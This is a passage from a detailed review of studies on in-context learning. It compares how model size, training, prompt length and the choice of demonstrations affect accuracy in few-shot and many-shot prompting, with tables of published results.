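Small models may be unable to infer a new rule, or they may be unable to override the old one. To separate these possibilities, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the familiar symbols with letters, so a model had to learn what "A" means in "5 A 4" instead of learning that "+" now means multiplication. The scores for swapped symbols below are calculated from the differences they published.

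| Model | Swapped symbols, 8 | Swapped symbols, 512 | Letters, 8 | Letters, 64 | Letters, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.5% | 19.5% | 57.8% | 72.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 20.8% | 44.9% | 88.4% | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 29.3% | 52.5% | 87.1% | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.8% | 44.5% | 96.4% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

With swapped symbols, the 7B model scored 19.1% without demonstrations and 19.5% with 512. With letters, its score rose from 28.4% to 77.3%. The model could learn what an operator does from examples, but not when the operator already meant something else. This resembles the results with "foo" and "bar", where a small model learned meaningless labels much better than flipped ones.

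The letters also produced a typical ceiling effect. The 14B model trailed the 72B by eight points with eight demonstrations and by half a point with 64, when both were almost perfect. The 72B still learned faster, since it passed 95% within eight demonstrations and the 14B needed more.

Even the 72B model had more trouble finding some rules than applying them. On problems with reversed digits, it scored 24.9% with 512 demonstrations and 85.3% when the prompt also stated the rule. Training matters as well as size. A 7B version of Qwen2.5 trained specifically for mathematics scored 25.3% on the altered arithmetic with eight demonstrations, almost four points below the general version, and didn't improve with more demonstrations. O'Brien and colleagues think such models fall back on standard arithmetic more readily.

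Two other studies also found that larger models use demonstrations more. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) compared models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on 19 simple mapping tasks. Cutting the prompt to a single demonstration clearly lowered the accuracy of the two larger models but lowered the smallest model's accuracy only a little, so the additional demonstrations had evidently not helped it much.

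*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, with no demonstrations and with 16. In most families, a model with about 30 billion parameters gained more than one with about 4 billion, though not on every task. This happened even though most large models already scored above 95% at identifying colors and shapes in real images, which left them little room to improve on those questions. On harder questions, Qwen3-VL 32B scored 86.9% without demonstrations, and it still had room to improve on real images with 16.

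### Seven sizes of Qwen with three demonstrations

Gains don't always rise or fall steadily with size. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) asked 20 instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions with instructions such as "Respond with only the letter." They labelled the options with letters, numbers or Roman numerals, and accepted only an exact match. They report that three demonstrations helped the Qwen models with 1.5, 3, 32 and 72 billion parameters, but not those with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion.

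This pattern refers to how often a model used a permitted label, whether or not the answer was right, so it isn't one of the four measures of learning. Points of accuracy gained on the same benchmark, MMLU-Pro, give a somewhat different picture:

| Parameters | Change in permitted labels | Change in accuracy | Change in accuracy, number labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −1.6 | +0.2 | +1.3 |
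| 1.5 billion | +2.4 | +1.9 | +5.4 |
| 3 billion | +6.6 | +4.9 | +9.7 |
| 7 billion | −9.1 | −1.4 | +0.3 |
| 14 billion | −3.4 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| 32 billion | +1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| 72 billion | +8.8 | +4.5 | +0.9 |

The last column is the best guide to learning because, with numbers, all seven models used a permitted label at least 98% of the time even without demonstrations, so they had almost nothing to gain from learning the form of the answer. The 3B model gained the most, rising from 31.6% to 41.2%. The 7B model started at 41.0% and also finished at 41.2%.

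More room to improve can't be the whole reason. The 0.5B model started at 13.6%, only slightly above guessing among ten options, yet demonstrations removed under 2% of its errors, compared with 14% for the 3B model. Perhaps a model has to know enough to answer some of the questions before demonstrations can help.

The 72B's results are less certain because Lim and Lim tested it on only about 600 questions, too few to distinguish a gain of one point from chance. Across all 20 models, three demonstrations produced no significant change in accuracy with any style of label. But one Llama 8B model gained 26.6 points when the options were labeled with letters and lost 13.6 when they were labeled with numbers.

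### Models trained to expect demonstrations

Small models gained far more than larger ones in relation extraction, the task of naming how two people, places or things in a sentence are related. Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, tested five models on nine datasets. Two demonstrations raised the F1 score of a 360-million-parameter model by 14 to 21 points and those of three models with 3 billion parameters by less than two on average. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.

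But this gain doesn't come from in-context learning alone, because Christou and Tsoumakas also changed the models' weights. They trained one version of each model on prompts without demonstrations and another on prompts with two, then tested each version on the same kind of prompt it was trained on. The gain is the difference in performance between the two versions, so it combines the effects of the training and the test prompt. To separate these effects, they also tested the second version without demonstrations.

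| Model size | Trained and tested without | Trained with two, tested without | Trained and tested with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 64.7 | 37.3 | 77.8 |
| 3 billion | 81.7 | 67.9 | 82.3 |

Training with demonstrations made the small models 27 points worse when the test prompt had none. Adding demonstrations to the test prompt raised their score by 41 points, for a net gain of 13. Christou and Tsoumakas conclude that the training mainly made the models dependent on demonstrations. They didn't test models trained without demonstrations but given two in the test prompt, which would have been closest to ordinary in-context learning.

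The small models made 37% fewer errors, compared with 3% fewer for the larger ones. The small models' extra room to improve doesn't explain this difference unless the highest achievable score is barely above the larger models' starting score of 81.7.

The choice of which results to average matters more. Christou and Tsoumakas left out two of the nine comparisons for 3B models because the versions without demonstrations had failed badly. One wrote reasoning markers instead of labels and scored zero, and the other used labels from the wrong datasets. Versions trained and tested with two demonstrations scored 78 and 55 points higher. Including these two comparisons would raise the 3B models' average gain from under one point to 15, which is more than the small models' 13. Excluding failures to answer with the allowed labels is reasonable in a study of how well models understand relations, but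 the small models' average may still include gains from correcting such failures.

### More points from a lower start

*How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) compared Llama 3B and Llama 8B on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. The comparison covered three datasets, with up to 15 demonstrations and ten random selections of them. The permitted label with the highest probability counted as the model's answer, so answers in the wrong form couldn't lower a score. The table compares each model's F1 without demonstrations to its best F1 with them.

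| Dataset | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Points gained, 3B and 8B | Share of errors removed, 3B and 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 62.4 to 73.1 | 77.1 to 82.2 | 10.7 and 5.1 | 28% and 22% |
| MNLI | 39.5 to 45.4 | 63.4 to 68.6 | 5.9 and 5.2 | 10% and 14% |
| SciTail | 32.2 to 56.6 | 78.2 to 86.5 | 24.4 and 8.3 | 36% and 38% |

The 3B model gained more points on every dataset, but the 8B model removed a slightly larger share of its errors on two of the three. Most of the 3B model's apparent advantage therefore comes from its lower starting score. Even with its best number of demonstrations, it never scored as high as the 8B model did with none. Choosing each model's best result also slightly favors the 3B model, because its scores varied more.

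The 3B model gained 24 points on SciTail, which has two labels, but it seems to have learned to use both labels without learning much about when to use each. Its starting F1 of 32.2 is well below what random guessing would achieve, which suggests that it initially gave nearly every question the same label. At its best, the correlation between its answers and the correct labels was only 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.74 for the 8B model.

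Another small model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, did far better. It has 3.8 billion parameters and rose from 50.8 to 80.6 on MNLI, while Google's Gemma 2 9B rose from 79.9 to 80.9. Phi-4-mini needed 15 demonstrations to catch up, and with only a few it gave almost every question the same label. It is only slightly larger than Llama 3B, so their different results must come mostly from how the companies built and trained them. Meta made Llama 3B by removing parts of the 8B model and then training what remained on the outputs of larger models, while Microsoft emphasized texts rich in reasoning.

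### News topics, and the Llama pair again

In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026), demonstrations let smaller models catch up completely with a larger one from the same family. Three Qwen3 models sorted 204 Ukrainian news texts into seven topics. Without demonstrations, the 8B, 14B and 32B models scored 35.8%, 40.0% and 57.8%. With a few demonstrations, they scored 73.0%, 75.0% and 72.5%, which are equal within the margin of error.

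The two smaller Qwen models gained 37 and 35 points, and the largest gained 15. If a perfect score is possible, the smaller models also removed a larger share of their errors (58% each, against 35%). But the best of the ten models that gave usable answers reached only 77%. If that is close to the highest possible score, all three Qwen models had little left to learn, and their final scores are weak evidence of which one learns best.

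On a harder task, predicting the outcome of Ukrainian court cases, demonstrations raised the 8B model's score by 9.7 points, lowered the 14B's by 0.5 and raised the 32B's by 1.5. The larger models still scored higher, with 37.2% for the 14B and 40.3% for the 32B, against 33.7% for the 8B. Ovcharov cut each demonstration to 300 characters to fit the prompts of smaller models, so the demonstrations may have omitted the facts that decided the outcome. The cases to be judged could be five times as long.

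Ovcharov also measured how much the demonstrations changed each model's internal state at the moment it answered, after subtracting the effect of random text of the same length. On the news task, the change was largest in Qwen3 8B (0.219), smaller in the 14B (0.168) and smallest in the 32B (0.139), and the gains followed the same order. A larger model may need less change because it has already inferred the task from the instruction.

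Llama 3.3 70B, the larger model in the Banking77 comparison, lost 2.5 points on the news task and one point on the court cases. Those losses amount to five news texts and two cases, so they could easily be due to chance. Ovcharov also ran this model at reduced numerical precision, which may have affected its scores.

Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, tested the same two Llama models as Upasani and colleagues, this time on 200 English news articles with four possible topics. They report F1:

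| Demonstrations | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.5 | 90.7 |
| 1 | 86.5 | 75.7 |
| 2 | 86.6 | 63.5 |
| 3 | 84.2 | 71.5 |
| 5 | 83.5 | 78.5 |
| 8 | 55.3 | 78.1 |

The 8B model gained 34 points from its first demonstration, probably by learning how to answer. It stayed ahead of the 70B model until the prompt had eight demonstrations, when it lost almost all of that gain. The 70B model had 38 points less room to improve, but that can't explain why the 70B got worse.

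Dwivedi and Soni suggest that a few demonstrations lead the 70B model to reason about them instead of just naming a topic. A simpler possibility is that one, two or three demonstrations can't cover all four topics. If the 70B model treated the labels in its prompt as the only ones allowed, it would do badly with few demonstrations and recover once they covered every topic, which is roughly what happened. This explanation requires missing labels to affect the 8B model less, since it received the same kind of prompt.

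The 70B model's scores also depend heavily on how Dwivedi and Soni extracted labels from its replies. With five demonstrations in the prompt, their first scoring program rejected 76% of the replies and gave the model an F1 of 25.6. A revised program raised this to 78.5. They attribute the first result to long replies that gave the label within a sentence, but their published code for the first program already searched the whole reply for a label. It is therefore unclear why the replies were rejected and how far to trust the corrected curve.

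## Why accuracy stalls or falls with hundreds or thousands of examples

Accuracy often stops rising long before the context window is full, and sometimes it falls. This happens even though a prompt with hundreds of demonstrations gives the model far more to learn from than one with only a few, and rarely leaves out any of the permitted labels, as a shorter prompt may. Researchers have proposed three main causes. The model may spread its attention over too much text, it may make poor use of very long prompts, or the demonstrations may repeat or contradict one another. None of these affects only large models or only small ones. The larger model has tended to decline first in Meta's Llama family, but the smaller one did on one test of Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

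### Gemini 1.5 Pro with up to 8,192 demonstrations

In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro with hundreds or thousands of demonstrations on a wide range of tasks. Compared with a short prompt, the best long prompt raised the model's score by 15 points on planning deliveries and by 36 points on a parity task. The parity task was to state, after each of 20 binary digits, whether the number of ones so far was odd or even.

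More demonstrations didn't always help. In *Focused Large Language Models are Stable Many-Shot Learners*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024) count six of 11 benchmarks on which Gemini scored best with fewer demonstrations than the maximum tried. Accuracy on competition mathematics peaked at about 125 demonstrations and then declined. Accuracy on GPQA's science questions was also higher with 125 demonstrations than with 250, although that test has only 198 questions.

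Prompt length alone doesn't explain these declines. The parity prompts still helped at 540,000 tokens. On XSum, a collection of news articles with summaries, Gemini's summaries got worse after 50 demonstrations, or roughly 20,000 tokens, and sometimes included invented dates and times. As the same XSum prompts grew, its summaries of articles from a different collection kept improving.

The content of the demonstrations also matters. In the mathematics experiment, Agarwal and colleagues kept the same problems but replaced the human-written solutions with the model's own solutions that reached the right answer. Accuracy was about five points higher, levelled off at around 25 demonstrations and did not drop significantly up to 500.

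The model's loss on the human solutions didn't rise when its accuracy fell, so it hadn't become worse at predicting them. A mathematics problem has many correct solutions, so a model can get better at predicting one of them without becoming more likely to solve the problem. A curve that fits loss well may therefore miss a decline in accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues compared two sizes of Gemini 1.5, the smaller Flash and the larger Pro, only on translation. With 997 demonstrations, Flash matched Claude 3 Opus and beat GPT-4 Turbo at translating English into Bemba, although it had started well behind both. On Tamil, Flash still trailed Pro. Pro kept improving with almost every increase in the number of demonstrations, so the comparison can't show which size declines first.

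### Looking up similar examples

In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues found steady gains and no significant declines on most of their tasks. They tested several 7-billion-parameter models on classification and allowed only valid labels as answers. Going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised the accuracy of a Llama 2 model with an extended context window by 37 points on average. The table shows how many demonstrations that model needed to reach 95% of its best accuracy.

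| Task | Labels | Demonstrations needed | Most tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, broad question types | 6 | 75 | 2,000 |
| TREC, detailed question types | 50 | 500 | 2,000 |
| NLU, requests to an assistant | 68 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Banking77 | 77 | 750 | 1,750 |
| Clinic-150, requests on many subjects | 151 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

On tasks with more labels, accuracy keeps rising up to a larger number of examples, partly because a random selection needs more examples to cover every label. When Bertsch and colleagues removed half of the labels from Banking77 and Clinic-150, accuracy levelled off with fewer examples, though the number usually fell by less than half.

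The Llama 2 model reached 88.0% on Banking77 with 1,750 demonstrations. That nearly equals Llama 70B's best score in Upasani and colleagues' experiment and beats the newer Llama 8B, which reached 82.3% with three times as many demonstrations. The test messages differed, and restricting the Llama 2 model to valid labels must have helped it. Still, the limit that Llama 8B seems to reach on this task doesn't apply to all models of its size.

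To find out how the models use so many demonstrations, Bertsch and colleagues divided 500 Banking77 demonstrations into blocks of 50. Each demonstration could attend only to its own block, the two blocks before it and the first block in the prompt, while the test message could attend to everything. Accuracy fell only from 80.0% to 77.5%. With blocks of fewer than ten demonstrations, accuracy was close to zero.

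They conclude that the model mostly looks up relevant examples instead of combining them all into a general rule. Gemini's results on lists of numbers also suggest this, since its accuracy roughly tracked that of a simple program that copies the labels of the most similar examples. But the attention experiment shows only that examples far apart in the prompt hardly need to exchange information. The model could still draw on all 500 when it processed the test message, so it may have combined many of them then.

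Llama 70B still led the 8B by 7.8 points with 3,850 demonstrations from Banking77. If accuracy depended only on looking up a close match, size should make little difference once the prompt contains one. The attention experiment can't explain the 70B's lead because it included no larger model. Bertsch and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 3,000 demonstrations from Clinic-150. Both levelled off early, though they kept giving fewer invalid answers. These results don't show whether size matters, because no smaller model from either family was tested under the same conditions.

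### Attention spread over many demonstrations

Attention weights add up to one, so every added demonstration reduces the weight on the question. The size of the reduction depends on softmax, the operation that gives a token with score s a weight of e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all the tokens.

Suppose the question and each demonstration have 20 tokens, and every demonstration token scores 0. If the question's tokens each score 2, they contribute 20 × e² ≈ 148 to the sum, and each demonstration contributes 20. With ten demonstrations, the question gets 148/348 of the weight, or 42%.

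| Demonstrations | Question's share if its tokens score 2 | Question's share if they score 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 94% |
| 100 | 7% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 13% |

Raising the question's attention score by 3 keeps its share of attention the same with about 20 times as many demonstrations (e³ ≈ 20). If larger models separate relevant from irrelevant text more sharply, dilution should set in at a larger number of demonstrations than in smaller models. That counts against dilution as the reason for Llama 70B's drop. The regression networks in Shi and colleagues' theory have no softmax, which helps explain why the theory can't predict a decline.

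Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of diluting attention by adding blank spaces after each of 100 demonstrations. The model, LongChat 7B, had to count how often the letter A appeared among five candidates. More spaces reduced its attention to the question and its accuracy. Since the spaces carry no information, the amount of text itself seems to have lowered accuracy. But the spaces also moved the demonstrations further from the question and made the prompt look unusual, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

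Their remedy, FocusICL, changes how the model attends to the prompt without retraining it:

1. It ignores the demonstration tokens that receive the least attention, between 10% and 40% of the total.
2. It splits the demonstrations into batches that can't attend to one another, and adjusts the position numbers so that each batch appears to come directly before the question.
3. It combines the results from all the batches, giving more weight to those with higher attention scores.

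Every batch includes the question, so the question's share of the weight no longer shrinks as batches are added. In the example above, ten batches of ten demonstrations would give it 42% of the weight instead of 7%. Yuan and colleagues compared this method with ordinary prompting and with using the number of demonstrations that worked best on separate data. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks, with 80 to 448 demonstrations available.

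| Model | All demonstrations | Best number of demonstrations | FocusICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongChat 7B | 51.3% | 52.0% | 56.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 59.2% | 59.9% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.1% | 82.5% | 83.1% |

FocusICL gained 3.3 points on average over ordinary prompting. For Llama 3, using fewer examples alone achieved two thirds of the gain. FocusICL also brings every batch of examples close to the question, so it would help even if the real problem were the distance between the examples and the question.

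Yuan and colleagues also claim that weaker models benefit from more demonstrations before they decline. They base this on LongChat, the weakest of their three models, which usually peaked latest. The claim resembles Upasani and colleagues' idea of "over-conditioning" in large models, but Yuan and colleagues' models are all about the same size, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. LongChat also has the longest context window (32,000 tokens, against 16,000 for Vicuna and 8,000 for Llama 3), so it may have peaked later because its developers prepared it for longer prompts.

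### Prompt length and training on long texts

The number of demonstrations and the length of the prompt usually rise together, but *L0-Reasoning Bench* (2025) allows their effects to be separated. Llama 3.1 70B had to carry out simple programs and write down every step, and the demonstrations showed worked examples with different numbers of steps. Each cell shows accuracy and prompt length.

| Demonstrations | Short records | Long records | Extra-long records |
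|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.2% (1,500 tokens) | 36.3% (8,400) | 34.6% (13,000) |
| 8 | 66.7% (2,700) | 43.1% (16,000) | 38.6% (27,000) |
| 16 | 71.1% (5,000) | 46.6% (32,000) | 36.9% (53,000) |
| 32 | 75.5% (9,500) | 39.9% (64,000) | 23.4% (100,000) |

Accuracy peaked at 16 demonstrations with long records and at eight with extra-long ones, and both prompts contained about 30,000 tokens. With short records, accuracy held steady even at 64 demonstrations, which took up only 19,000 tokens. On this task, prompt length predicts the decline much better than the number of demonstrations. The experiment used only the 70B model, so a smaller Llama model might have declined earlier or later.

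The prompt length a model can handle depends on the task. Zou and colleagues distinguish tasks that require a model to find similar examples from tasks that require it to understand all the examples together. They argue that most existing many-shot classification tests are of the first kind. *AdapShot* (2026) summarizes their results as showing that models can handle 64,000 tokens on such tasks, but some get worse at 16,000 tokens when they need to understand all the examples.

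Accuracy often falls near the end of the context window. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) reports that translation scores levelled off after about 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of demonstrations and declined as the prompt approached the model's limit. The size of the decline varied with the model and the type of text. The paper suggests dispersed attention as a cause. Arora and colleagues saw many models get worse at the end of much shorter prompts, and excluded that decline when fitting their curves.

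Some of the lost accuracy may come from answers in the wrong format. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) compared short prompts with prompts of 250 to 400 demonstrations on school mathematics, competition mathematics and GPQA. The model scored lower with the long prompts, partly because it broke the required answer format more often. So demonstrations can teach a model the format at first, but adding many more can make the prompt so long that the model is less likely to follow the format.

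Llama 70B no longer beats Llama 8B on the longest prompts in the long-context benchmarks from Yen and colleagues and Zou and colleagues. Qwen2 72B, which is about the same size as Llama 70B, held steady in Zou and colleagues' benchmark. This suggests that Llama 70B lost its advantage because of how Meta trained it rather than because of its size.

*MachineLearningLM* (2025) offers more evidence that training matters. Its model, which had extra training on many-shot prompts, gained over 15% on classifying rows of data tables between 8 and 512 demonstrations. It kept improving up to 1,024, in prompts up to four times as long as those in its training. OpenAI's o3-mini gained only about 1.8% between 8 and 512 and got worse after 64, while GPT-5 mini gained 4.7%. The comparison mixes model families and starting scores, so it can't isolate the effect of size, but it shows that the task itself doesn't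 cause the plateau.

### Redundant demonstrations

Adding more examples of the same kind eventually teaches a model little. Bertsch and colleagues compared randomly selected demonstrations with ones chosen because they shared words with the test message. On Banking77, the chosen demonstrations did better by 51.5 points with one demonstration but by only 4.9 with 1,500, presumably because a large random selection usually contains similar messages anyway.

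Redundancy better explains why accuracy stalls than why it falls. The extended Llama 2 model still scored 93.0% on Banking77, one point below its best, when demonstrations chosen in this way filled its context window. This is further evidence that something other than redundancy caused Llama 8B's accuracy to collapse when Upasani and colleagues filled its window with similar messages.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, tried to choose demonstrations that together represent the whole training data. They trained a short sequence of artificial tokens to make a small model perform the task, then calculated each training example's gradient, the direction in which that example would change those tokens. They picked the demonstrations whose average gradient was closest to the average over all the training data.

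Across nine tasks, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B scored almost five points higher on average with 128 demonstrations chosen this way than with 128 random ones. The smaller models in the two families gained between two and five points, with no clear trend by size. With 1,024 demonstrations, the method's advantage on the four tasks tested shrank to between 0.1 and 3.9 points.

### Seven models with 4 to 128 demonstrations

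The same experiments provide one of the broadest comparisons by model size. Zhang and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 3 and five of Qwen2.5 with 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 randomly chosen demonstrations. They plot the full curves and, for every model and task, list the score with 128 demonstrations and the average over all six prompt sizes. Subtracting the average from the final score shows whether a model was still improving. The table lists four tasks with fixed answer options first, then five in which the model writes code or a formal version of a sentence.

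| Model | Tasks with fixed options | Tasks with written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +2.9 | +12.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | +4.2 | +14.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.3 | +10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −3.8 | +11.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +1.3 | +13.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.2 | +14.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.4 | +14.0 |

The type of task matters far more than model size. Every model was still improving on tasks with written answers, and the larger ones were improving slightly more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that longer answers give a model more to learn from. On tasks with fixed options, the Qwen models had mostly stopped improving, whether they had 3 billion parameters or 72 billion.

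The smaller models didn't catch up over this range. Llama 3 70B led the 8B by 11.5 points on average across all six prompt sizes and by 13.3 points with 128 demonstrations. Qwen2.5 72B led the 3B by 17.0 points on average and by 19.4 with 128 demonstrations. Some Llama prompts held fewer than 128 demonstrations because of the models' short context window, but the same limit applied to both sizes.

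The worst result came from a mid-sized model. On MNLI, which has three possible answers, Qwen2.5 7B was the most accurate model with four demonstrations and the least accurate with 128. It scored either 31.88% or 31.94% with each of the seven methods for choosing the 128 demonstrations. These near-identical scores suggest it gave almost every question the same answer. The 3B and 14B versions scored above 50% with random demonstrations, so size doesn't explain the failure.

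Zhang and colleagues tested as many as 1,024 demonstrations only on Qwen2.5 72B. Its accuracy fell from 61.6% to 55.1% on MNLI and from 86.6% to 77.6% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending to a short scene. Another table in the paper gives 58.2% for MNLI with 128 demonstrations, which would halve the MNLI drop. Accuracy rose on two tasks with written answers, from 36.7% to 42.1% on Break and from 38.2% to 52.7% on SMCalFlow. The MNLI prompt contained about 44,000 tokens and the Break prompt about 63,000, so length alone can't explain why accuracy fell on MNLI but rose on Break.

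### Conflicting solutions and reasoning models

When demonstrations include worked solutions, two that look alike can still lead the model toward different methods. In a geometry example from Chung and colleagues, the test problem asks for a length in a right triangle with a line drawn from the right angle to the opposite side. The most similar demonstration also involves right triangles, but its solution relies on 60-degree angles and doesn't work for the test problem.

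On geometry, number theory and questions about detective novels, prompts with the most similar problems did worse than prompts with the least similar problems or with unselected ones. The order of the examples also mattered more as their number grew, which didn't happen on classification tasks. These results fit the idea that solutions can conflict, although Chung and colleagues didn't count how often the methods in a prompt conflicted.

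They argue that the kind of model matters more than its size. Adding more worked solutions often hurt models that answer directly, including Llama 3.3 70B on mathematics. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, mostly improved. When they switched off reasoning in two Qwen3 models with 128 demonstrations in the prompt, accuracy on geometry fell by 4.4 points for the 8B model and 7.3 for the 14B. This shows that reasoning helps with geometry, but not that it helps a model learn from demonstrations, because they didn't also switch it off with a short prompt.

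The pattern has exceptions. With the original order of demonstrations, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 76.0% on geometry with 16 demonstrations and 75.8% with 128. Qwen3 14B fell from 76.0% to 72.7% on the detective novels.

The two Qwen3 models come from the same family and release, so they can be compared by size. The table shows their accuracy on number theory, averaged over five random orders, with solutions from the dataset and with each model's own solutions.

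| Demonstrations | 8B, dataset's solutions | 14B, dataset's solutions | 8B, own solutions | 14B, own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83.5% | 86.3% | 83.6% | 89.3% |
| 32 | 85.2% | 88.1% | 87.4% | 92.2% |
| 64 | 88.0% | 88.9% | 91.1% | 93.3% |
| 128 | 86.9% | 91.2% | 88.5% | 94.4% |

With both kinds of solution, the 8B model got worse between 64 and 128 demonstrations while the 14B kept improving. The first fall is within the variation between demonstration orders, but the second is not. When the 8B received solutions written by the 14B, its accuracy dropped much further, from 89.6% with 32 demonstrations to 81.2% with 128. This pattern is the opposite of what we would expect from over-conditioning in large models. It doesn't hold on geometry, where both models did better with 128 demonstrations than with 16, and the 8B gained more points (9.4 against 6.9).

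On number theory, the 14B model gained more from using its own solutions (3.0 to 4.5 points) than the 8B model did (0.2 to 3.0). This doesn't support Chung and colleagues' suggestion that stronger models benefit less from their own solutions because they learn more easily from other people's.

Their Llama results look more like those on Banking77. The 70B lost accuracy on mathematics with more demonstrations, whereas the 8B rose from 23.6% to 32.8% on geometry as demonstrations increased from 16 to 90. But the 8B's scores varied by four to eight points with the order of the demonstrations, and the two models again came from different releases. The 8B also did better, at about 36%, when the demonstrations were solutions it had generated itself that ended in the wrong answer. It evidently had trouble following the dataset's correct solutions, so its later gains may have come as much from getting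 used to their style as from learning geometry.
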